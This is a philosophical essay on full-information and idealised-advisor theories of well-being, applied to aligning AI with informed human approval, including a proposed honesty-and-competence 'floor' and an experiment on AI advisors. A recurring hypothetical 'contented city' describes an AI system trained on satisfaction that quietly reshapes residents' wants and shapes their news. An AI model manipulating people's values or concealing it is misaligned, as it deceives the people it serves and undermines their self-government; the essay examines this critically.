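Kazeev and Phan (2026) brought a similar idea to AI in a June workshop paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue that developers should not train AI systems towards people's aggregated preferences or the varied values of different populations, because even coherent and widely shared preferences can lead societies into dysfunction. They propose a non-negotiable "floor" with four parts, each of which evaluators can check against something other than approval.

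| Part of the floor | Its role | How evaluators could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The goal that the system pursues | Results named in advance, such as whether a treatment worked or a business survived |
| Factual accuracy | A limit on how it pursues the goal | Calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores |
| Honesty | A limit | Whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities when testers reword the question |
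| Lawfulness | A limit | Whether rules apply predictably and impersonally, by institutional benchmarks |

The system may not break the limits to serve the goal, and if it can't help a user within them, it should refuse. Kazeev and Phan give a good reason for this. A system that aimed only at good outcomes would discover that some lies are useful. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment, for example, are more likely to keep taking it. Treating honesty as a limit rules out such lies even when they work. Within these limits, the system should adapt to local conventions and to real differences in values, such as how much weight a culture gives to family obligations.

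Kazeev and Phan cite surveys to show that majorities often hold values that would violate the floor, but some of these surveys are better evidence than others. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people very or quite commonly get jobs through personal connections. They were describing the practice, and many of them may hate it. The answers about bribery are better evidence, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. But Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, so the same people might well answer differently if the institutions improved.

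The floor is a list of properties for an AI system, whereas an objective list names things that make a human life go well. The contented city illustrates the difference. The floor would have prevented the city from arising as it did, because the developers trained their system on satisfaction ratings, and Kazeev and Phan tell developers to optimise for outcomes instead of approval. They also count an answer as dishonest if the system strategically omits things to win approval, so a system that concealed what it was doing to people's wants would probably not meet the floor.

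But a system could be open about everything and still end up with residents who want only pleasant chats and videos. Under this proposal, competence is judged by the user's own goal. If the residents' goal is now an agreeable evening, a system that provides one is competent, and it need not say anything false or break any law. Kazeev and Phan recognise that people may disagree about the right outcome. In their example, advice about education could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They leave that choice to people as a legitimate trade-off between values, so the floor does not settle whether the city has lost anything by giving up its council.

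Kazeev and Phan's proposal also relies on informed approval more than its rejection of preferences might suggest. They describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with, and they ask researchers to build systems that learn what people would prefer given accurate information about consequences. Their other defence doesn't depend on approval. Accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, much as Rawls thought "primary goods" are useful whatever a person's plan of life. They contrast the floor, which rules out deceiving people, with coherent extrapolated volition, which would have an AI deceive people if idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. They also observe that nobody could extrapolate anyone's volition without accuracy and competence, which testers can measure today.

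This makes the floor easier to justify than a full list of human goods, but someone still has to choose what it includes. Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their list is a Western, post-Enlightenment package presented as neutral. They grant that any defence they offer belongs to a tradition, but answer that what matters is the kind of target. Accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, while a view about gender roles has no outside standard and can only reflect what some population prefers.

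That distinction doesn't settle what belongs on the list, however. We can use an outside measure to check whether a system has hit a target, but not to decide whether the target was worth having. For example, we can check how many blades of grass a robot has counted, but nobody proposes to make that part of the floor. Kazeev and Phan chose accuracy and honesty because they think these matter, and most people will agree with them. It would be harder to get agreement on a longer list that included friendship or self-government, and more tempting to let a company's own staff decide.

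They suggest that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons, and that affected communities, researchers and regulators be able to challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern much of the floor in practice. Open challenge is a sensible protection against a company that writes a list to suit itself, as long as people care enough to use it. In the contented city, where nobody stands for election, they may not.

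## Rosati's alienation objection

The councillor who sits through twenty years of meetings without ever caring about them is an awkward case for objective list theorists. Railton's theory seems to have an advantage here. In *Facts and Values*, he held that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must connect with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. An ideal advisor seems to meet this requirement safely, because the advisor is the same person with better information.

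Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that theories like Railton's can violate this requirement. A+, his ideal advisor, will naturally find her own recommendations compelling. But A is the one who has to live by them, and they may mean nothing to her. This is alienation, the failure of a supposed good to connect with anything the person cares about or could come to care about. (Rosati also doubted that a coherent advisor of this kind could exist, but the alienation argument supposes that she could.)

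### The tactless friend

Rosati's example, which Norlin describes in his review of the article, is a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Call her Marta, and suppose that she isn't cruel. She believes people are better off hearing the truth, and she has never had much sense of how it feels to hear it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about or could come to care about.
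2. An ideal advisor must fully grasp what each of the person's options involves, and for this she may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. To grasp how Marta's remarks hurt her friends, Marta's advisor has to feel for them.
3. These capacities change what the advisor cares about. Marta's advisor minds the hurt, so she wants Marta to hold her tongue.
4. Marta doesn't mind the hurt, and she may not care what a more empathetic version of herself wants either.
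5. The advisor's recommendation may therefore connect with nothing that Marta cares about. In that case tact isn't good for her, although the full-information account implies that it is.

Railton requires the advisor's knowledge to be complete and vivid, and Rosati only needs it to be true that such knowledge would change what many people care about, which seems likely. Someone might object that the advisor can understand the friends without feeling for them, since a good con artist knows very well how his victims feel and doesn't mind. Marta's advisor could then know everything and remain as indifferent as Marta. But the con artist probably manages his work by not imagining his victims' distress too vividly, in which case he lacks the vivid knowledge Railton requires.

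Norlin compares Marta to someone who hates chocolate and has no need to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. The comparison is a little unfair to Railton, who asks what A+ would want if she were in A's place. An obsessed advisor who knew she was about to lose her taste for chocolate would presumably order something else. Marta's advisor can't adjust so easily. If she sets her sympathy aside when she imagines being Marta, she will recommend tact only where it brings Marta something she already wants, such as more invitations, and the advisor's deeper understanding of the friends won't have changed Marta's ends. If she keeps her sympathy, she will recommend tact for the friends' sake, and Marta can dismiss the advice.

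A defender of Railton could say that the example confuses Marta's good with morality. Railton explains much of our objection to cruel desires by saying they are not morally good, which leaves open whether satisfying them is good for the person who has them. Marta's bluntness may be bad for her friends but good for her. This is a fair point about the friends' hurt, but Rosati's argument doesn't depend on that hurt. Marta's advisor also knows what it is like to have a friend confide in her, and may want that for Marta's own sake. Marta finds confidences tiresome, so this recommendation appeals to her no more than the other one.

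### Ordinary optimal conditions

Altering Marta's brain could make her care about confidences. But, as *On the limits of idealized values* points out, enough rewiring could make a person devoted to eating bricks. Rosati therefore has to specify the conditions under which a person's caring counts. She can't just use the person's current condition, because then friendship would stop being good for a woman whenever depression kept her from caring about it.

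Rosati uses "ordinary optimal conditions". In Norlin's summary, a person is in these conditions when she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) describes them more fully as conditions that people can normally attain and that suit thinking about one's own interests. The person is calm and rational, isn't asleep, drugged or hypnotised, and isn't overlooking information within easy reach. Lonnie could reach these conditions by reading a leaflet about dehydration once he had calmed down. Marta could reach them on a quiet Sunday, after a friend had told her why two other friends stopped calling.

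In the contented city, the system's news feeds largely determine what information residents can easily find. A resident can be calm, sober and attentive to everything around her, as Rosati requires, and still know nothing about the training that made her want less.

The 1996 article doesn't require that a person would care about the thing itself under ordinary optimal conditions. It proposes a looser requirement, "two-tier internalism", on which something can be good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

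- If she were in certain improved conditions, and about to take her actual self's place, she would care about the thing for her actual self.
- The improved conditions are ones whose results matter to her. Under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself in them.

The improved conditions serve the same purpose as Railton's idealisation, but Rosati doesn't decide in advance how large the improvement should be. The person has to regard the improved self's wishes as worth heeding.

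This requirement is less conservative than it may sound, because Marta can meet it without feeling any attraction to tact. It is enough that she respects what she would want after, say, a month of frank conversations with her friends. But she might reject the wishes of a self with five times her present sympathy because she considers that woman soft. Rosati offers the two conditions only as a minimum, so meeting both doesn't prove that something is good for Marta.

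The second condition suggests that anyone designing an AI system around informed approval could ask people which improved versions of themselves they would listen to. Their answers would be a kind of actual approval, so anyone could check them. But a resident whose AI tutor taught her to distrust ambitious people might refuse to listen to the version of herself who would condemn the city, and some people might refuse every improvement. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers someone with very little interest in the truth, and wonders whether it is justified to build full information into that person's idealisation anyway.

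Sarch (2011) rejects internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that something can make a person's life go better in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for this view and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, confidences may be good for Marta however little she cares about them, and Rosati's argument fails at its first premise. But this would be an odd way to defend Railton, who also wanted a person's good to engage her. A theorist who gives up that requirement can simply say that close friendship is good for Marta, as objective list theorists do, and needs an advisor much less.

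### Whether the verdict would move her

Railton's own defence concerns how people would react if they learned what their advisors wanted. He imagines someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it is really part of her good. Typically she feels she knows too little, or suspects that a few striking features have captivated her. A favourable verdict from her advisor would reassure her, and an unfavourable one would add to her worry, though perhaps without removing the desire. If she became "genuinely and vividly convinced" that full reflection didn't support the desire, she would presumably count this against acting on it.

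People often do react in this way. A man on his way to get a tattoo may well turn back if something convinces him that he would regret it. But the person Railton describes already has a doubt, and her advisor's verdict helps to settle it. Marta has no doubts about her manner. If she did, she would probably wonder whether she had missed some fact, whereas her advisor disagrees with her mainly because the two of them feel differently. Marta already half knows that her remarks sting, but she might need the sympathy she lacks to become vividly convinced that this is a reason not to make them. Zhuang's David is in a similar position if he learns that his informed self loves music but he has no feeling for it himself.

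Railton presents all this as psychology, and he thinks naturalistic theories of value should take such tendencies as basic. The tendency could therefore exist in most people but be missing in Marta, and on his theory her advisor's verdict would still determine what is good for her. Norlin also considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted, and leaves it open.

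### Marta's ideals

An advisor's recommendation might still appeal to something in Marta that her everyday behaviour doesn't show. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's objection that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivational system, meaning whatever now moves her to act. Rosati thinks such accounts can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because a person's ideals may conflict with what now moves her. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are also part of her motivational system.

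This reply works well if Marta has always wanted to be the friend people turn to in trouble. Her advisor recommends tact because of an ideal she already has, and she can see the point of the advice when she is calm. But if Marta instead admires an aunt who never softened a word, her ideals give her one more reason to ignore her advisor.

Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person in beneficial ways, so the changes don't deprive her informed judgments of authority. Many of the changes, such as a better memory or fewer mistakes in reasoning, are surely beneficial by almost anyone's standards. Greater sympathy is harder to assess. If calling it beneficial means that the fully informed Marta would be glad to have it, the argument assumes the authority that Rosati disputes. If it means that sympathy is good for Marta for some independent reason, we need an account of that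 reason, which the advisor was supposed to provide. It could also mean that Marta's present ideals favour becoming more sympathetic, but that depends on whether she takes after her aunt.

### Giving the advisor less information

Norlin thinks Rosati's arguments work only against the requirement of full information and don't refute a wider family of theories. He compares this family with the standard account of colour, on which to be yellow is to look yellow to suitable observers in suitable light. Similarly, a person's good might be whatever would look good to her if she were well informed, which needn't mean knowing everything. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept the resulting theory.

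An advisor with this limit would know that Marta's friends go quiet after her remarks, that two of them have stopped calling, and that she is likely to be lonely at seventy. If Marta can't imagine how it feels to be the target of those remarks, the advisor wouldn't know either. The advisor would probably still recommend some tact, and Marta would easily see why.

A drawback of the limit is that it gives the advisor all the person's incapacities, whatever caused them. Suppose the city's AI tutor raised a resident on short, easy tasks, and she now can't imagine enjoying a three-hour debate about a budget. Railton's A+ could imagine it for her, but her limited advisor couldn't, and might well endorse the evenings of pleasant chat. The more a system narrowed people's imaginations, the more favorably their advisors would judge it.

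Norlin's proposal could allow for what the resident would be able to grasp after a year of practice. This would help a good deal, and it fits the spirit of Railton's theory, which takes into account Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes. But a year on a council might change what she cares about as well as what she understands. An advisor with enough practice could be as much a stranger to her as the empathetic advisor is to Marta. A less idealised advisor is easier for the actual person to heed, but also corrects less of what the system has done to her.

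### The galaxy-sized advisor

Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to be very different from Lonnie, because a little medical knowledge is enough to give him the right advice about the milk. But Carlsmith thinks a fully informed advisor would be more like a god, with a memory and powers of representation far beyond any human's. He complains that people often treat full information casually, as though an ordinary human could have it after a few modest improvements. As an illustration, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy.

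Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world, where enormously complex patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines that seem in some strange way to flow. The machines are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the appeal to Joe in his current state, but says warily that it is "kind of like happiness" and compares it to abstract jazz. Joe asks whether it is conscious, and Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he can see the point of. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

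Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. He can't tell whether that process would let him see something precious or turn him into an alien who happened to start out as Joe.

Joe's inability to understand the recommendation doesn't by itself discredit it. Lonnie may never understand why clear fluids help, but he already wants to feel better and will notice when he does. Joe can't grasp the recommended end itself, so even if he got the mirror world, he couldn't recognise it as something he had wanted all along.

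Carlsmith's case also differs from Lonnie's because Joe is choosing between whole worlds. If Joe asked only how to spend his own evenings, galaxy Joe could consider Joe's tastes and capacities and might recommend more jazz. But some proposals would have an AI act on humanity's informed wishes, and that AI would be making choices about whole worlds.

A defender could describe galaxy Joe as the last in a long series of Joes, each slightly better informed than the one before. Railton notes that a series of limited changes in belief can add up to a large one, though he uses this to argue that an informed self's desires may be definite. But even if each Joe respects the judgment of the next, the first may not respect the judgment of the last. A woman of twenty may trust the judgment she will have at twenty-five, and at twenty-five the judgment she will have at thirty, and so on up to eighty, but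 at twenty she may still be unwilling to let her eighty-year-old self choose her career.

When Carlsmith wonders whether the mirror world would be good relative to him, he is tempted to ask how he would feel about it if he really understood it, and that question seems to him to have an answer. He concludes, however, that hypothetical selves can't tell people what to value unless people choose to let them. This is close to Rosati's second condition, which doesn't rule out the mirror world for everyone. On calm reflection, someone with great faith in enhanced intelligence might heed an advisor like galaxy Joe, while someone else might stick with the puppies.

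### An experiment with AI advisors

People can consult AI advisors, which may agree or disagree with them for various reasons, though they cannot consult an informed self. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 121 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant filled in a 21-item questionnaire about personal values and then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another. For each dilemma, the researchers worked out which option was favoured by the value on which the participant had scored higher.

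In one dilemma, the user must choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows what the three advisors recommended to a participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, and how often participants chose each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
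| Shares the participant's reasons but not the decision | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Shares both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares the decision but not the reasons | Go to the party | Going shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |

Participants saw the three replies side by side and picked the advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They picked the advisor who argued from their values to the opposite decision more often than the other two, by 8.3 and 10.1 percentage points, and both differences were statistically significant. This is moderately encouraging for Railton and Beaulieu, because it suggests that Marta might listen to an unwelcome verdict if her advisor could argue for it from something Marta values.

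The other comparisons are less encouraging. Two advisors recommended the same decision, one for the participant's own reasons and one for alien reasons, and the difference between them was only 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So participants didn't simply prefer advisors who shared their reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that participants may have liked hearing an alternative that rested on values they endorsed. The researchers also prepared a fourth kind of reply, which argued for the opposite decision from the opposite value, but each participant saw only three. The missing advisor would have been the closest to Marta's, who disagrees with Marta because the two care about different things. Without it, the experiment can't show whether people turn away from such an advisor.

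The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and the participant might have decided differently. Someone who scores high on benevolence may still think it sensible to stay home and prepare. The advisor classified as disagreeing with her would then be the only one who agreed with her, so some of the 40% may reflect an ordinary preference for agreement.

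In the last part of the experiment, participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would say. The earlier preference faded. Among participants who picked an advisor, the balance between the one who shared only their reasons and the one who shared both moved 12.9 points towards the latter, and no advisor had a reliable lead. Participants chose no advisor in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message for their review, and 38% about whom to let act on their behalf. The drafting tasks were different, but consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. The rise from 12% to 38% is therefore good evidence that people are more willing to consult an AI advisor than to let it act for them.

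People with stronger preferences between the competing values were also more likely to decline help with drafting. The third of participants with the strongest preferences declined it in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. Having an advisor that matches their values may matter most to the people with the strongest preferences.

All these choices were hypothetical, so participants didn't follow or reject any advice. The researchers also didn't measure whether a reply changed anyone's mind, so Railton's prediction about how people would react to an informed verdict remains untested. The advisors differed in their decisions and reasons, but none had the superior knowledge that is supposed to give A+ her authority. Participants might have deferred more to an advisor who plainly knew things they didn't. Even so, people can care what an advisor wants without letting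 it decide. A resident of the contented city could be eager to hear what her informed self would say about reviving the council and still insist on casting the vote herself.

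## Whether a fully informed self gives one answer

A resident who asks what her informed self would say assumes that she has one such self and that it holds one opinion. In the mid-1990s, Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed self might have no standpoint from which to form an opinion, and David Sobel argued that each person would have too many informed selves. If acceptable idealisations of the same person disagree, it is indeterminate what she would approve of if she were fully informed.

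### A self that could live any life

Rosati's second argument is that no coherent ideal advisor could exist. Norlin (1995), in his review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates it with a choice between ice cream flavors. Someone deciding between licorice and peach can taste both, and her tastes stay the same whichever she buys. Choosing between very different lives is harder because each life would change the person who lives it.

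Marta, who tells her friends their faults, could spend the next forty years learning to notice how other people feel, or she could train herself not to notice. To know both lives from the inside, her advisor would have to be someone whom other people's moods affect and also someone who shrugs those moods off and enjoys the freedom, and normal people can't be both. An advisor could fully appreciate each life only by taking on whatever character it required, and Rosati thinks such an advisor would have no character of her own with which to prefer one life to the other.

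If the advisor kept Marta's character while comparing the two lives, she would have a standpoint from which to judge them. But she would probably remember the sympathetic life as Marta would, as forty years of fussing over people.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible. A good novelist can write a tender character and a callous one, both convincingly, and still know which she would rather be. Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate, reports two similar replies. Beaulieu argues that an advisor with a good enough memory could appreciate viewpoints that differ from her own. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, argues that the advisor can assess a life from facts about it without adopting its viewpoint.

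Rosati could answer that the novelist knows callousness only in part, and that full information was meant to replace such partial acquaintance. That seems right, but it limits her conclusion, because her argument is strong against an advisor who appreciates every life completely but fairly weak against one who knows a great deal.

Another solution is to give the advisor a standard for comparing lives, so that she doesn't need a character of her own. In a master's thesis that Gwern also discusses, Stephen Campbell has an idealised agent compare lives two at a time by how satisfying they are, with a points system for ties. He admits that the ranking would not be perfectly precise, but neither is anyone's ranking of ice creams. A chameleon could probably make these comparisons, since she only has to recognise which life felt better. But the standard now determines which life is better, as the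 advisor's own preferences did in Railton's theory. Satisfaction is also a poor standard for the contented city, because the developers trained their system to make people satisfied.

### Sobel's four objections

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach, the most ambitious form of idealisation, "unworkable" and raised four objections to it, though he later defended idealisation against Enoch.

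He called one of them the problem of too many voices. People's outlooks change as they age, so the advisor's opinions depend on the age at which the idealisation starts. Ines, a resident of the contented city, wanted to be mayor when she was ten. Now, at thirty, she likes her evenings of videos and chat, and at sixty-five she may want something else. Fully informing her at each age may produce three advisors who disagree. Choosing the advisor based on her thirty-year-old self because she is thirty now seems arbitrary, since the decision will also affect her at sixty-five. Combining the advisors' opinions raises the same problem as adding the original Bob's scores to the altered Bob's. The three might agree once they knew everything, but someone would have to argue for that.

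A person's answer can also depend on which option she takes. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Eden Lin advised looking at a person's attitude to a thing once she has it. In this case, following that advice makes marriage worse than single life if she marries, and better if she doesn't.

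Another problem is how the advisor gets her information. Sobel held that people can't properly evaluate some lives without living them, and that living one life can keep them from experiencing another without bias. Suppose Ines's advisor lives all of Ines's possible lives in turn and remembers each. By the time she reaches the quiet evenings, she has already been a mayor, a surgeon and a nun. She can no longer experience those evenings as Ines does, because Ines has known little else.

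Sobel therefore considered an advisor with amnesia, who forgets each life before starting the next and regains all her memories at the end. The amnesia keeps memories of earlier lives from affecting each experience while she is having it, but she makes her choice after those memories return. An evening that felt delightful at the time may then seem wasted, because she remembers it alongside years of surgery. If so, she has lost the view of the evening that the amnesia was meant to preserve.

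Remembering so many lifetimes at once might also drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who did would be too different from Ines to speak for her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Muehlhauser and crazy88's essay, questioned whether an advisor should judge a life by how it seems to the person living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an idealised version of himself to treat that as a reason to supply it. He would prefer an advisor who judges possible experiences by his current values, including his current opinions about acquiring new desires. This handles the heroin case well and makes the amnesia much less necessary. For Ines, however, it brings back the problem of the starting self, because the system has been shaping her current values for twenty years.

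Sobel's remaining objection is that the advisor might think Ines better off dead. The advisor has known something close to perfection, so she may see Ines's life as many people would see their own after an accident that caused severe brain damage. Sobel worried that she would be reacting to how much worse Ines's condition is than her own, which reveals little about how good Ines's life is. He did not claim that death is never the best option.

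Yudkowsky's reply draws on research in psychology. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and they feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. Any idealisation that produced consistent preferences would therefore have to replace such reactions with judgments about the outcomes themselves. An advisor who judged this way would not regard Ines's ordinary life as a catastrophe. This answers the objection fairly well, provided there is a correct way to make the replacement. If some of Ines's reactions contradict others, someone has to decide which to keep.

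### What makes conditions ideal

Even if every advisor stayed sane and wished Ines a long life, a defender of the test would have to explain why one set of ideal conditions is the right one. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) shows how many choices this involves.

Brandt limited the information to the science of the person's own day. Loeb, quoted by Gwern, objected that this gives "an implausibly relativized account of individual good". Smoking damaged lungs in 1900 just as it does today, and it would be strange if it became bad for people only when scientists published the evidence. Loeb also pointed out that even without this limit, learning enough could take lifetimes, and a person's judgments might keep changing as they learned more.

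An advisor's reaction to an experience can also depend on how many times she goes through it. If she samples Ines's evenings once, she may find them charming. After fifty samples she may be bored, and after five hundred she may be bitter. Requiring her to be well informed doesn't determine which number is correct.

Gwern complains that both Loeb and Sobel treat the ideal agent as though it had human weaknesses, when a sufficiently powerful mind need not get bored or go mad. Loeb apparently anticipated this objection and appealed to the laws of psychology. Gwern replies that the laws of physics allow many kinds of mind besides ours.

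Gwern is probably right about what is possible. But to remove the advisor's human weaknesses, we have to decide what replaces them, and those decisions may affect the verdict. Ines, for example, finds out what suits her partly by getting bored. An advisor who can never be bored might recommend the evenings, while one who bores as easily as Ines might recommend the council. An inhuman mind could keep the advisor from breaking down, but there could still be several possible advisors who disagree.

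Gwern also thinks Sobel's argument is too demanding because it seems to depend on the assumption that a system for judging lives must never err. Every ethical system can err, so fallibility can't be a fault specific to full-information accounts. This reply works for anyone who treats informed approval as evidence of what is good, but it is less help to someone who thinks informed approval is what makes things good.

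### Learning the same facts in a different order

Two advisors who know all the same facts may still have different desires because they learned the facts in a different order. (Velleman's point that people can represent one fact in many ways adds another source of variation.)

Beliefs need not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If Ines gets two pieces of evidence about whether it will rain and updates correctly on both, probability theory guarantees that she ends with the same estimate whichever came first. No similar rule governs desires. Suppose Ines has two experiences, one that adds 2 points to the strength of her wish to join a council and another that doubles it. If she starts at 3, she ends at (3 + 2) × 2 = 10 when the addition comes first, but at (3 × 2) + 2 = 8 when the doubling does.

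Two fully informed versions of Ines could also want opposite things for her, depending on the order in which they learned things. Suppose her idealisation includes sitting through a three-hour budget debate and reading the developers' private records. If she reads the records first, she learns that the training shrank her wants, goes to the debate angry and determined to get something back, and finds it absorbing. If she attends the debate first, she is very bored and grateful to the system for sparing her such things. When she then reads the records, she sees the training as a favour.

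In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith notes that people's actual values often form by accident. For example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. An idealised self would eventually read Seneca anyway, along with everything else, but he might do so after other books had already formed his character, and take something different from it.

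Railton recognised the problem and suggested two ways to begin answering it. One starts from small changes in belief. We usually think there is a fairly definite answer to how a person's desires would change if he learned one more thing. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change in belief can be a long series of such small ones, so the facts that settle each small step might together settle what A+ would want. Railton admitted that this depends on "a big 'if'", namely that the order of the changes makes no significant difference in the end.

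The phrase "in the end" makes his position easier to defend, since early differences may wear off. People often like a colleague after a year even if they disliked him at first, and the bored Ines might come round after a hundred better debates. Other differences probably grow. One Ines already loves councils and the other already finds them pointless, and both may find support for what they feel in each new fact about councils.

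Railton's other suggestion would make the order irrelevant. People with markedly different desires, about careers or styles of life for instance, usually have markedly different beliefs too, and their desires become more alike as their beliefs do. If full information fixes everything A+ believes, which is Railton's second big "if", it may therefore fix most of what she desires. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, we could work out A's interests from facts about A, without referring to A+.

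Such a theory would be very useful, but the pattern Railton describes is weak evidence that one exists. Desires shape beliefs as well as being shaped by them. A young man who wants to be a priest, for example, will read a lot of theology. And a couple married for forty years can agree on every fact about the seaside but disagree about whether to retire there. Railton added that the advisor's beliefs would be definite only "given a choice of language", which comes close to conceding Velleman's point. He offered both suggestions as a start and did not say how definite a person's interests might be.

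### A parliament of informed selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 proposed a method that accommodates the disagreement. An AI would simulate many versions of Ines, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. It would then appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote on what is best for her and trade with one another. The parliament is adapted from an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

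A parliament answers the problem of too many voices by giving them a procedure for reaching a decision. It also avoids both objections about amnesia, because each member lives only one life and has nothing to forget. Muehlhauser and crazy88 were less sure that it solves the problem of the advisor who thinks Ines better off dead, since a parliament of exalted beings might vote for that too. They also noted that no member would have the experience to compare her own life with all the others. If most paths to full information lead to madness, an AI that picked members at random could create an insane majority.

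The members might also act in their own interest. A reader of the essay worried that each member would argue for whatever life made the original person most like that member, or prolong the debate to go on existing.

Even a sane and public-spirited parliament can fail to decide. Suppose three informed versions of Ines consider three lives. In life A she helps revive the council, in life B she keeps her pleasant evenings, and in life C she moves to a town the system never reached.

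| Informed self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records first | A | B | C |
| Sat through the debate first | B | C | A |
| Visited the other town first | C | A | B |

The self who began with the records and the self who began with the town both prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The records and debate selves prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But the debate and town selves prefer C to A, so C also beats A two to one. Each informed self has a consistent ranking, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in the eighteenth century.

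Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the circle remains, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. If the parliament votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. Whoever sets the order can choose Ines's life for her. Points don't help either, because with two points for a first place and one for a second, every life scores 3.

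Asking how strongly each self feels may break the deadlock. Suppose each rates the lives from 0 to 10:

| Informed self | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records first | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Sat through the debate first | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Visited the other town first | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 12 |

Life B now wins. But this assumes that 10 points from one self mean as much as 10 from another. If the self who visited the town feels everything twice as intensely as the others, her ratings should be 8, 0 and 20. The totals become 18, 16 and 22, and Life C wins. Comparing the intensities would require a standard independent of all three selves, which the parliament was meant to make unnecessary.

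Trading can help when there are many decisions. One member might concede on the council in return for getting her way about where Ines lives. But trading can't help much when a single choice settles nearly everything, as the choice between these lives does.

A parliament may still be worth consulting. Muehlhauser and crazy88 wrote that they would feel better informed about their values if they knew what their parliament had decided, and Ines could learn a lot from a three-way split.

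### Three ways to choose the idealisation

We could avoid the circularity by showing that one of the three selves is the right one to ask. Carlsmith considers three ways of picking the right idealisation, but finds a fault in each.

We could choose the idealizing procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate, because a fully informed person has no facts left to learn. But Ines's difficulty may not come from a lack of information. If she wants both comfort and a say in how the city runs, and what she knows now doesn't settle which matters more, it is unclear why knowing everything would. The procedure will need more instructions, such as how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition, or whether to consult her when she is calm or moved.

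Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories if such theories have a good record of being true. As with Enoch's watch, that defence needs an independent truth, and the view Carlsmith is examining allows none. The instructions will reflect the values of whoever wrote them. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. Someone could perhaps build a godlike mind starting from an ant, but it would be odd to let that mind decide what is good for ants.

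Another way is to choose the procedure based on the person's actual attitudes. If Ines trusts calm reflection and distrusts committees, her idealisation would use reflection and avoid committees. This has the same appeal as Rosati's requirement that a person must care what her improved self would want. But Ines may be as torn about procedures as she is about councils. Telling her to use the best procedure wouldn't help, because she would first have to decide which one is best.

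It is also unclear why Ines's opinions about procedures should outrank her other desires. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want this. Most people hope that Harriet's idealised self will lose the cruel desire and keep the wish to be rid of it. But both are desires, and that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority. And if Ines's present attitudes determine which procedure is right, she can't be wrong about it. But people think they can be wrong about such things, and they often abandon a method of deciding when they see that it would make them give up something they cherish.

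Using the procedure Ines would choose if she were idealised is circular, because we would already need a procedure for idealising her. Requiring only that the resulting self approve of the procedure would let far too many procedures pass. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. His idealisation could include the novel or leave it out, and the resulting self would approve either way, since the egoist would be glad he read it and the altruist would be glad he didn't. Someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

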